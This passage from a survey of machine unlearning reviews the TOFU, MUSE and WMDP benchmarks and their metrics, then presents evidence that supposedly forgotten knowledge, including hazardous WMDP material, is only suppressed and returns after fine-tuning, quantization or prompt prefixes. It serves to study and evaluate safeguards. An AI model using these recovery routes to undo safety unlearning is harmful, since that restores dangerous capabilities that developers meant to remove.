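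Cianfarani and Cohen note that people may adapt, deciding whether to ask for deletion after they see how earlier deletions changed the model, or act collectively, as when a guild of novelists votes to withdraw all its members' books. To find the worst case, they imagine requesters who want to lower the model's accuracy as much as possible. In a simplified setting, they prove that requesters who adapt or coordinate can do more damage than those who can do neither. In image classification experiments, requesters who chose images by their estimated value to the model did clearly more damage than random deletion.

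Some of this harm would occur even with perfect unlearning, because the remaining data are worse. Even so, the harm makes random forget sets a poor guide to conditions in deployment. Ascent also did worst on forget sets of valuable, related images.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, train the network to treat the images to be forgotten as it treats held-out images of the same classes. They report a better balance of forgetting and accuracy than the baselines they studied, across several datasets, architectures and sizes of forget set. But the method gives every forgotten image in a minibatch the same target, an average over held-out images. This suits a random forget set much better than one person's photos, which may be unlike anything in the held-out data.

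Deleting some people's data can also expose information about people who didn't request deletion. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Bob, who checks a model before its release, finds that it doesn't reveal his personal information and doesn't request deletion. After the company has processed other people's deletion requests and published the final weights, the model does reveal his information. They also cite experiments in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed the training examples most exposed to membership inference, and other examples became more exposed.

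## Language models: what the benchmark scores show

Retraining a large language model to check an unlearning method is usually too expensive. It would also be hard to decide what to leave out of the training data, because these models learn from trillions of tokens of web text and one fact may appear in many documents.

Two of the main benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, fine-tune a pretrained model on new text and then test whether a method can remove part of that text. The retrained model used for comparison takes little compute to make, because it only needs a second fine-tuning run that leaves out the forget set. A third benchmark, WMDP, covers knowledge that models picked up during pretraining. It has no retrained model for comparison and measures how many questions a model answers correctly.

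### TOFU: two hundred invented authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a first attempt, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "shadows" in the title, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, genre and other details in advance. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that none of these facts could have been in the pretraining data. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

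Model utility, one of the two scores TOFU gives each model, is the harmonic mean of nine results, from three measures each on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. A single bad result lowers it sharply. If eight results are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one on the forgotten authors. One of TOFU's questions is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer, historical fiction, and five wrong answers in the same form, such as romance. For each question,

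truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the paraphrased right answer)

where each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. A model that gives the right answer 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average has a truth ratio of 0.2. A model that has never read about Montenegro might give them all about 0.3, for a ratio of 1.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios from the two models. It finds D, the largest gap between the share of questions below any given ratio in one model and the share below it in the other. With n questions for each model,

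forget quality = 2 × exp(−n × D²), up to a maximum of 1

This is a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a gap this large if the two sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as a pass. The test gives sensible results in simple cases. When Maini and colleagues compared models retrained with different numbers of authors left out, the p-values on forgotten data were between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a retrained model with one trained on all the data, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

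The score depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. If D is 0.2, forget quality is 0.40 with the 40 questions about two authors, a comfortable pass, but 0.0007 with the 200 questions about ten authors, a clear failure. A pass on the smallest forget set is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on a larger one, and scores for forget sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

A broken model can also pass. If it gives every answer about the same tiny probability, its truth ratios are close to 1, much like those of a model that never learned the facts. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the utility score to detect such models.

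### Scores on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, ascent with a KL penalty, and training the model to say that it doesn't know, but none of these worked. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 1% of the data, it stayed useful, but its forget quality never rose above 0.01. On larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality, but only after becoming unusable. Some wrote gibberish after two passes through the forget set, such as a phrase ending in "running running running" in response to a question about an author's plans.

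Training on retained data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. When gradient difference removed 5% of the data, answers about the retained authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and general knowledge hardly changed. This fits the overlap account, because the retained authors are the most similar to the forgotten ones.

NPO did clearly better in tests by Zhang and colleagues, also on Llama-2-7B. When the forget set was 5% of the data, only NPO and its variants scored above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set did so while keeping most of the model's utility. After the researchers tuned the weight on the retain set, this combination scored above 0.05 even at 50% and 90%, with utility above 0.55.

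Giving the retain set more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added weight preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent but wrong biographies, as a retrained model would. In the 10% task, raising the weight from 2 to 5 made forgetting worse again.

These comparisons show each method at the pass where its forget quality peaked. This treats the methods alike, but a developer without a retrained model couldn't find that pass. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* still uses forget quality, combined with utility, to choose each method's settings.

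Researchers also disagree about the easiest task, forgetting 1%. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the older methods could pass it, but Maini and colleagues had not seen this. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the task as fairly straightforward, with every method close to the retrained model after one pass. Its experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may explain some of the difference, and a test with only 40 questions is bound to be noisy. Its results agree with the others at 5% and 10%, where gradient ascent and gradient difference quickly make the model less useful.

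### MUSE: six criteria

TOFU tests only short answers. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used whole texts: BBC news articles in one version and the Harry Potter books in the other. They started from models whose pretraining had not included the texts, and set six criteria for unlearning:

- The model doesn't reproduce the forgotten text word for word.
- It can't answer questions about the text.
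- Its outputs don't reveal that the text was in the training data.
- It still answers questions about retained material.
- It copes with larger forget sets.
- It copes with several requests in a row.

For the first, second and fourth criteria, the score measures how much of the model's output matches the right text, from 0 to 100. The third uses a membership inference test to distinguish forgotten passages from unseen ones. The test's AUC measures how well it separates the two groups. An AUC of about 0.5 is no better than chance, while values near 0 or 1 both mean almost perfect separation. The leakage score is the percentage by which the AUC differs from the retrained model's. On the news articles the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage score of −100 corresponds to an AUC of 0 and +108 to an AUC of 0.98. At −100 the model assigns far too high a probability to the forgotten text,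 and at +108 far too low.

The table gives the scores for news.

| Model | Reproduces forgotten text | Answers about forgotten text | Leakage | Answers about retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
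| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO both left the model unusable. Gradient ascent still had the best leakage score of the six methods, because an unusable model can pass this membership test, as it can pass U-LiRA.

NPO with training on retained text almost never reproduced the articles, and did so less than the retrained model, yet it answered questions about them far better than that model did. Gradient difference came close to the retrained model's score on those questions but lost half of its ability to answer questions about retained articles. On the Harry Potter books, gradient difference scored 10.7 for retained material and NPO with training on retained text scored 22.8, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model. On both sets of texts,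 NPO kept more than gradient difference, the corresponding ascent method, but still lost a lot.

The stopping rule may have affected these results. Lee and colleagues ended each run after the first pass in which the score for retained material fell below the retrained model's. On news, the original model was only 0.2 points above that level, so almost any damage ended the run, which may be partly why the methods with a KL penalty forgot so little. On the books, the original model was already below that level, so a run would normally have ended after one pass. Plain ascent and NPO must have lost everything in that pass, because the rule would have stopped them before a second.

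The methods also did badly on the last two criteria. The models became less useful as the news forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and less useful still with each of four successive unlearning requests. Lee and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for real use.

### WMDP: multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) is meant to measure whether a model has knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. Because publishing such knowledge would be dangerous, experts wrote questions on related material that is safer to release, and filtered out anything sensitive.

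Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. Unlearning aims to bring the WMDP score close to that without lowering scores on general tests, usually MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score doesn't prove a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

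In a later version of the paper, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, while Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also describes RMU as reducing the biology score without much loss on MMLU.

This is a better trade-off than ascent or NPO achieved on TOFU or MUSE, but the standard is looser because no one knows what a model trained without the hazardous material would score. Such a model might score above 25% by reasoning from ordinary biology. A model can also score 25% because its processing of hazardous text has broken down, which is roughly what RMU's loss optimizes for.

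### Putting forgotten and retained subjects in one question

All three benchmarks test forgotten and retained material in separate questions. Thaker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks, such as linking the two kinds of material. They found that supposedly forgotten information was still accessible in some cases, and that in others the model had lost much more of the knowledge it was meant to retain than its original score suggested. The researchers stress that the problem comes from properties many benchmarks share, and that they did not mean to discredit any particular method or benchmark.

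BLUR, a benchmark that Shengyuan Hu and colleagues published in 2025, includes queries that combine material the model should forget with material it should retain. Existing unlearning methods did much worse on it than on older benchmarks, and simple methods did better on average than more recent ones.

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, measured how WMDP content in the prompt affects a model unlearned with RMU. They put a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. The model's accuracy fell from 56.4% on MMLU alone to 29.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Inserting related material into the MMLU question lowered accuracy only to 51.5%.

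In one example, the model answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the same question, it answered "This is a saaaa". A model that had never been trained on dangerous biology would not be expected to do this.

Irrelevant text before a question should lower scores somewhat, but that doesn't explain all of the loss. Ling and colleagues also tested their own method, which moves the model's activations on forgotten text towards its activations on similar retained text, instead of towards RMU's random direction. That model scored 56.6% on plain MMLU and 43.0% with a WMDP question in front. The RMU model had the same score on plain MMLU but scored almost 14 points lower than Ling's model when the WMDP question was added. The choice of where to move the activations clearly matters, though even the better model lost 13.6 points.

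### Questions that link several facts

Removing a fact from a model should also affect answers that depend on it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, built questions that require combining facts. For example, the question "On which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?" doesn't include the word "France", but answering it requires the facts that he was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe.

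The questions required six kinds of reasoning: following a chain of facts, applying a general rule to one case, recognising someone under another name, combining conditions, eliminating alternatives, and rejecting a claim because something it implies is false. A language model wrote the questions from Wikidata facts and the Harry Potter books. Other models then checked that each question broke down into the right facts and had only one answer.

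Their forget quality, unlike TOFU's, is the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning, so a drop from 80% to 20% scores 75. The table shows some of the results for three methods.

| Model and method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
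| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent | 17.6 | 34.1 | 17.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 15.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 |

Testing with only one kind of question can give a misleading result. In both models, NPO looked far less effective on indirect elimination questions than on direct ones. RMU showed the opposite pattern on Llama, where it seemed to remove little when tested with direct questions but a great deal when tested with elimination questions.

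It is less clear how much of this is remaining knowledge. The models learned these facts in pretraining, so Qian and colleagues had no retrained model to show how many questions a model without the facts would get right. An elimination question that names the alternatives may partly give away the answer. A fall in accuracy can also come from general damage to reasoning. On the Wikidata facts with Llama, a newer method called PALU had a forget quality of 93.0% but halved the model's score on a separate reasoning test. RMU kept 99.2% of that score but forgot much less. None of the six methods in the study combined strong forgetting with undamaged reasoning.

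### The case for a controlled test

Questions about real people and places are closer to everyday use than TOFU's, but nobody can say how often the real facts appeared in the training data or how the model would answer without them. Maini and colleagues deliberately gave up realism. TOFU's authors are fictional, so the model can learn about them only from TOFU's data, and anyone can produce the retrained model with a short fine-tuning run.

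They also argue that the setting is fairly realistic, because the people most likely to request deletion are private individuals who appear in only a few documents, perhaps in one Wikipedia article. An invented author resembles these people more than a film star or a president does.

TOFU also makes the task easier than it would be in practice by supplying the exact forget and retain sets. This makes its negative results more informative than its positive ones. If a method badly damages a model under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to succeed when the developer must first work out what to forget and what to keep. A good result shows that the method can remove recently added facts from one model, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test knowledge from pretraining.

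### Grading the metrics

By 2025, researchers were using so many scores that papers were hard to compare. OpenUnlearning, a shared codebase that Vineeth Dorna and colleagues released that year, runs many methods on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP under the same conditions. It also tests the metrics themselves for faithfulness and robustness. A metric is faithful if it distinguishes models that learned the target facts from models that never did. It is robust if its result for an unlearned model still holds after compression or further training. Metrics sometimes gave conflicting results for the same model.

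*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen metrics on models that handle both images and text. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which TOFU uses, was the most faithful but did less well on robustness. BLEU, a much older score that counts shared runs of words, was the most reliable overall. Reporting both is useful because a model may closely match the retrained one at first but stop matching it after a small change.

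They also compared ten methods, each tuned in the same way, on the task of forgetting 10% of the data. Gradient difference tied for the best overall score with MIP-Editor, a recent method that edits selected parts of the network. Gradient difference produced more forgetting, while MIP-Editor preserved more of the model's general ability. A simple method from the first TOFU paper could therefore still match much newer ones in late 2026.

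The comparison used MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles with pictures. The benchmark failed a check in another study that year, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026). After Khan, Laga and Sohel trained the models themselves, the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly, and the retrained model 6.2%. The original model had so little to forget that differences between methods were no larger than chance could produce. Chen and colleagues trained their models separately and may have got them to learn more, but the result shows why anyone comparing methods should first report how much the original model knew.

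### An audit of 234 models

Khan and colleagues studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and found three kinds of faults that could spoil an evaluation before any unlearning begins.

The first was duplicated data. MMBench, a popular set of multiple-choice questions, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats them with the answers in a different order. If researchers split the rows at random, about half of the questions in the forget set also end up in the retain set, so the model keeps training on questions it is supposed to forget.

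The second was lenient scoring, where some pipelines leave the answer options out of the prompt and accept any reply that contains the right letter. Under this rule, a model that had not been trained on the questions scored 87% with the correct answer key and 84% with a key that deliberately marked wrong letters as right. The rule also hid most of what the original model had memorised. On the forget set, the original model beat the retrained one by 18 points with proper scoring but by only 4 with the lenient rule.

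The third kind was coding errors, which Khan and colleagues introduced on purpose. Correct training raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on unseen questions. Training for a single pass cut this gap to 2 points, and computing the loss on the question as well as the answer removed it. Both runs finished without an error message. A researcher who made either mistake would have tested unlearning on a model with almost nothing to forget. Two other suspected errors were harmless.

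Khan and colleagues then removed the duplicates, fixed the scoring and unlearned 234 models, using six methods, three learning rates and three base models. Retrained models still answered between 77% and 82% of the forget questions correctly, because they could work out many answers without having seen the questions. Scores far below this range were a sign of overshooting. In 64 of the 234 models, accuracy on the retain set fell below 70%, which Khan and colleagues count as a collapse.

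The ranking of the methods depended on the learning rate. On MMBench with LLaVA, one of the base models, methods with lower forget accuracy generally matched the retrained model more closely at the lowest rate. At the highest rate the order was exactly reversed, and the method that forgot most was furthest from the retrained model. SalUn came closest at the lowest rate, gradient difference at the middle rate, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set at the highest. Testing all the methods at one learning rate could therefore make any of these three look best, depending on the rate.

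Of the 170 models that hadn't collapsed, 132 were closer than the original model to the retrained model's accuracy on the forget and retain sets. But the internal activations of 159 of the 170 had moved further from the retrained model's. The size of the edits may partly explain this, since any large change moves a network away from where it was. Khan and colleagues also had only one retrained model for each setting, so they couldn't show how far apart the activations of two retrained models would normally be.

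## Whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Khan and colleagues' audit showed that a model can move closer to the retrained model's accuracy while its internal activations move further from the retrained model's. Matching that accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the weights still hold the material the model was meant to forget.

### What the two words mean

Researchers cannot read knowledge directly from a model's billions of weights, so they test for it indirectly. They might question the model as it is, after a little more training, or after storing its weights with fewer digits. They might also examine the activations in a middle layer. To compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, they apply the same test to both and score both on the forgotten material.

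- Removal means that the unlearned model scores no better than the retrained one, on average over many runs, whatever the researchers do to the pair.
- Suppression means that the unlearned model scores no better when someone simply asks it, but scores better after some other treatment.

The (ε, δ) definition of unlearning already requires removal. It limits how much unlearned models may differ from retrained ones, and this also limits the difference in anything computed from the models, including their scores after further training.

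If any treatment separates the two models, the knowledge was not completely removed, but failing to separate them doesn't prove that it was. Removal can also be partial. A model might completely lose 40 of 100 facts, or keep a faint trace of all 100.

### From "it comes back easily" to "it was still there"

Most evidence of suppression relies on the same argument:

1. The unlearned model does badly on the forgotten material.
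2. After a small change to the model, it does well.
3. The change didn't supply the answers.
4. So the answers were still in the weights.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* describes hundreds of small experiments that test unlearning in language models by fine-tuning them further. Almost every method raised the loss on the forget set, but further fine-tuning typically restored accuracy almost at once. According to the report, this suggests that the unwanted abilities were "merely hidden". Golatkar and colleagues made a similar argument about image classifiers in 2019.

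The claim that the change didn't supply the answers is the weak part of this argument. If the further training uses the forgotten examples, the model may be learning them again. Learning them quickly doesn't by itself show that the model had retained them, because a classifier that has seen thousands of cat photos will quickly learn 100 more, whether or not it once trained on those particular photos.

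Researchers compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten examples, giving both the same further training. Whatever the retrained model gains must be new learning. If it gets 60% of the forgotten examples right after 50 steps and the unlearned model gets 90%, only the extra 30 points suggest that something was left in the unlearned model's weights. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model failed this kind of test, because it learned Korean much faster than the English-only model whose predictions it had copied.

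### Measuring the speed of relearning

Earlier researchers often timed relearning in seconds. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, object that this reveals little about how the learning proceeds. They measure

delay = sum over relearning steps of (current error on the forget set − lowest error reachable)

A model that relearns slowly has a high error for many steps, which makes its delay long. But the sum also includes the error before any relearning. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. Both models can reach an error of zero.

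| Model | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Unlearned, with overshooting | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 |

The unlearned model has recovered almost everything after two steps, yet its delay is longer because ascent had pushed its loss so high.

Tran and Woo's theorem has the same feature. For a bowl-shaped loss and suitable gradient steps, each step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining excess loss, where κ is the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its shallowest. After t steps the excess is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times what it was at the start, and adding this up over all steps gives

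delay ≤ κ × (excess loss at the start)

With κ = 50 and a starting excess of 2, the delay is at most 100. Gradient ascent can double that limit just by doubling the starting loss.

Tran and Woo then design an unlearning method to make the delay as long as possible, by combining ascent with weight decay and random noise in the weights. This may well make forgotten data harder to recover, but the goal is to match the retrained model's delay, and a longer delay isn't always a closer match.

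A method built to resist relearning can also pass a relearning test by making the network hard to train on anything. Researchers can check for this by teaching the network unrelated facts and seeing whether it learns them at a normal speed.

### Training on some facts and testing others

For knowledge that a language model picked up in pretraining, there is usually no retrained model to compare with. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger got round this by making sure that the further training couldn't teach the answers they tested. Using the years of historical events as an example, the test goes like this:

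1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model briefly on some of them, with the right answers.
4. Ask it about the others.

Training a model on the dates of some events encourages it to try to answer similar questions, but it doesn't reveal the dates of unrelated events. For example, the date a treaty was signed doesn't reveal when an unrelated bridge opened. Accuracy on the other events should therefore rise if the model had only stopped giving the dates, and stay low if unlearning removed them, since trying to answer wouldn't help.

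Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the targeted facts, and tested them on the others. With current unlearning methods, this recovered up to 88% of the pre-unlearning accuracy. No method they tried came close to halving accuracy on the untaught facts after this training, even at strengths that had begun to damage the model.

The 88% includes lucky guesses. If a model originally answered 80% of four-choice questions correctly, 88% of that is 70.4%. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model has recovered 45.4 of the 55 points it originally scored above chance, or about 83%. Correcting for guesses therefore changes little. The figure is a minimum for what the weights held, because a different kind of further training might have recovered more.

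A serious objection to relearning tests on connected material is that a model could quickly rebuild a removed subject from its remaining knowledge. For example, a model that has lost the plot of a novel but retains information about its genre and its author's other books might rebuild much of the plot from a few chapters. The objection is much weaker when the tested facts are chosen because they are unrelated.

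Training on some questions might also teach a model how the question writers choose their wrong answers, which would help it guess the rest. Randomly generated facts rule this out, and Deeb and Roger included invented pairs of names and birthdays, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. At first they could recover these facts too, but some names appeared twice with different birthdays. When they fixed the mistake and repeated the experiment, they could recover nothing, and unlearning seemed to have removed the birthdays from the weights.

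That result shows that short fine-tuning can sometimes remove facts, and that the test doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. In a further check, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays by changing one set of layers and then applied gradient ascent only to other layers. The facts must still have been in the model, because the layers used to teach them were left unchanged, and the test recovered them.

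The correction did not change the results for the three sets of facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger therefore warn that experiments on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge. This affects TOFU, which uses fine-tuning to teach the model about invented authors. The warning is based on one dataset, though the result held over several runs. The birthdays may have been easy to remove because the model learned them late, or because random facts have no connection with anything else it knows, but the cause isn't clear.

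### When nobody teaches the facts again

In 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues found that training an unlearned model on a small amount of text only loosely related to the forgotten material was often enough to reverse the unlearning. They call this benign relearning. After training on general encyclopedia-style information about Harry Potter, for instance, a model again produced passages from the books word for word. The training text didn't contain those passages, so they must have come from the model's weights.

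A small artificial experiment in the same study suggests how this can happen. The model learned lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and then unlearned the pair. Further training on lists that included "Anthony" but not "Mark" brought the pair back, more readily when the two names had appeared together more often in the original lists. Unlearning seems to have mostly stopped the model from writing "Anthony" and left the link to "Mark" in place.

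Rounding a model's weights, an even smaller change, can have the same effect. Companies often round weights to save memory, which is called quantization. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of models that had unlearned news articles and books. With methods that also protect retained text, the models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits, which allows each weight only 16 values. Rounding to 8 bits had much less effect.

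Suppose, for example, that training set a weight to 0.270 and unlearning lowered it to 0.262. Storing the weight in 4 bits allows only 16 values. If these are 0.125 apart, both numbers round to 0.250, and the effect of unlearning on this weight disappears. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.008 apart, and the two numbers round to 0.273 and 0.266, so most of the difference remains.

Unlearning methods tend to change the weights only slightly, because they limit damage to the model by using a low learning rate and training on the retain set. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues suggest larger steps, restricted to the parts of the network that matter most for the forget set. Larger changes can survive rounding of the weights, but they are also more likely to harm everything else the model has learned.

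Of these tests, rounding is the least open to the objection that the model relearned the text, because it involves no training and no data. The rounding result also qualifies the encouraging finding about birthdays. The models in this experiment had learned the news and book texts by fine-tuning, so learning a text late doesn't guarantee that unlearning will remove it.

Neither finding depends on someone trying to undo the unlearning. Developers routinely fine-tune and compress models for unrelated reasons, and a test run before those steps may no longer describe the model people end up using.

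### What image networks keep inside

An image classifier can seem to forget a class when only its last layer has changed. The earlier layers turn a photo into a list of features, and the last layer turns the features into scores for each class. Lowering one class's score is enough to stop the network from predicting that class, even if the features still distinguish it as clearly as before.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, looked for this on a larger scale than earlier studies, which had usually removed a few classes from a small dataset. They made three kinds of network forget between 100 and 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photos.

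Features can't be compared one by one, because two networks trained separately may use different features or put the same ones in a different order. Kim and colleagues therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in effect asks whether two networks find the same pairs of images alike. In its simplest form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the tables of features from the two networks, with one row for each image and the average of each column subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

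They also scored each unlearned network by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained network's. They measured the gap in accuracy on each of four groups of images (forgotten and retained, from both the training and the test data), subtracted each gap from 1, and multiplied the four results. A network that is two percentage points off in every group scores 0.98⁴, or about 0.92.

Kim and colleagues tested methods for making ResNet-50, a common image network, forget 100 random classes. Several methods scored well on accuracy, but every unlearned network's features were more similar to those of the original network than to those of a network retrained without those classes. The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure used. Across their experiments, current methods either badly degraded the features or mainly altered the final classifier.

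Similar features don't prove that the network retains anything specific to the forgotten classes. A short round of fine-tuning nearly always leaves a network closer to its starting point than to a network trained separately from random weights. A network retrained without some dog breeds will also have good features for dogs in general, because it still learns from the other breeds.

Kim and colleagues address part of this problem with a harder version of the test, in which they choose classes to forget that resemble those in a new task, such as recognising objects in offices and homes. A network retrained without the forgotten classes should do worse on the new task than the original, so an unlearned network that does as well as the original has probably kept something it should have lost. They measure performance by finding each new image's nearest neighbours among the network's features,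 which requires no further training.

Other researchers freeze an unlearned network's features and train a new last layer to recognise the forgotten classes. This result, too, has to be compared with the retrained network's. If a new last layer classifies 75% of the forgotten images correctly using the unlearned network's features and 70% using the retrained network's, most of that success is not due to incomplete forgetting.

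### Inside unlearned language models

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines individual neurons in language models that other groups had put through unlearning. A neuron in these models is a unit that, when active, adds a fixed list of numbers to the signal passing from layer to layer. Researchers can therefore compare each neuron before and after unlearning and see which way it pushes the model's answer.

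Shone and Dunlap tested methods for unlearning the cybersecurity part of WMDP and conclude that most of them appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of 23 public models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

For that count, Shone and Dunlap removed the letters A, B, C and D from the answer options and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. On the usual choice between letters, some of the unlearned models did little better than guessing. A model might do badly with letters and well with the full text if unlearning had damaged its ability to pick a letter or disturbed some other late step in its computation.

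WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, and a model without the knowledge might still work out some of the answers. But most of the 14 unlearned models apparently kept whatever the original models used to find the right answers, whether memory or reasoning, so their low scores on the usual test can't show that unlearning removed it.

The methods lower the score in two different ways. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to withstand further training), the right answer seems to form in the middle layers and then be overridden near the output. According to 新智元, neurons normally active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and with TAR the increase could be several hundredfold. Such a broad disturbance near the output may help explain why ascent so often harms performance on unrelated text, although general damage can have other causes.

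Other methods disturb the calculation much earlier, and only when the text is about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as Goel and colleagues' white patch. Here the trigger is the subject of the text. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test belonged to this group.

RMU is designed to do something similar, since it trains the model to produce arbitrary activations on hazardous text. An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found that RMU works mostly by filling the model's activations with "junk" on such text, and that the model kept much of its underlying ability to write coherently about it. If hazardous text triggers this junk, that would also explain why putting a WMDP question before an ordinary one made the answer so much worse in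 Ling and colleagues' tests.

In several of the models that Shone and Dunlap studied, changes to a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons accounted for part of the suppression. Facts themselves usually involve more neurons. In a companion study, removing a fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. This plausible wrong answer is closer to what a retrained model might give than the gibberish that some unlearning methods produce.

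Facts also share neurons, so the overlap problem occurs even at the scale of a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching off this neuron to remove the program's name would also weaken the unrelated answer about the Gospel.

The nine models that didn't rank the right answer first on most questions may have lost more knowledge, or unlearning may have disrupted their processing so much that this measure couldn't detect what remained. Low probabilities for the right answers fit both explanations.

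Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) also found that unlearned models could do well on standard tests of forgetting and still have little resistance to determined questioning.

### When suppression may be enough

Suppressing knowledge without removing it may be enough if the harm comes only from what a model outputs and the company running it keeps control of the weights. For example, someone whose phone number a chatbot sometimes recites may mainly want it to stop, and suppression that works in ordinary use would achieve that.

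Suppression can also be enough for repairing a classifier. If a factory's image classifier gives false alarms because of mislabelled training photos, its owner needs it to classify new photos correctly. How quickly it could relearn the old mistakes doesn't matter if nobody will train it on them. But the owner should test it again after any fine-tuning or compression, since either might bring the fault back.

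Suppressing dangerous knowledge may still deter casual misuse when people can use the model only through a company's service, and the company can combine suppression with other safeguards. Suppression is a poor safeguard if the weights are published, because the developer cannot control how others train or store the model. It also does not satisfy a request to delete someone's data, because the standard for deletion is a model retrained without that data.

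## Ways to give fine-tuning a target or a guarantee

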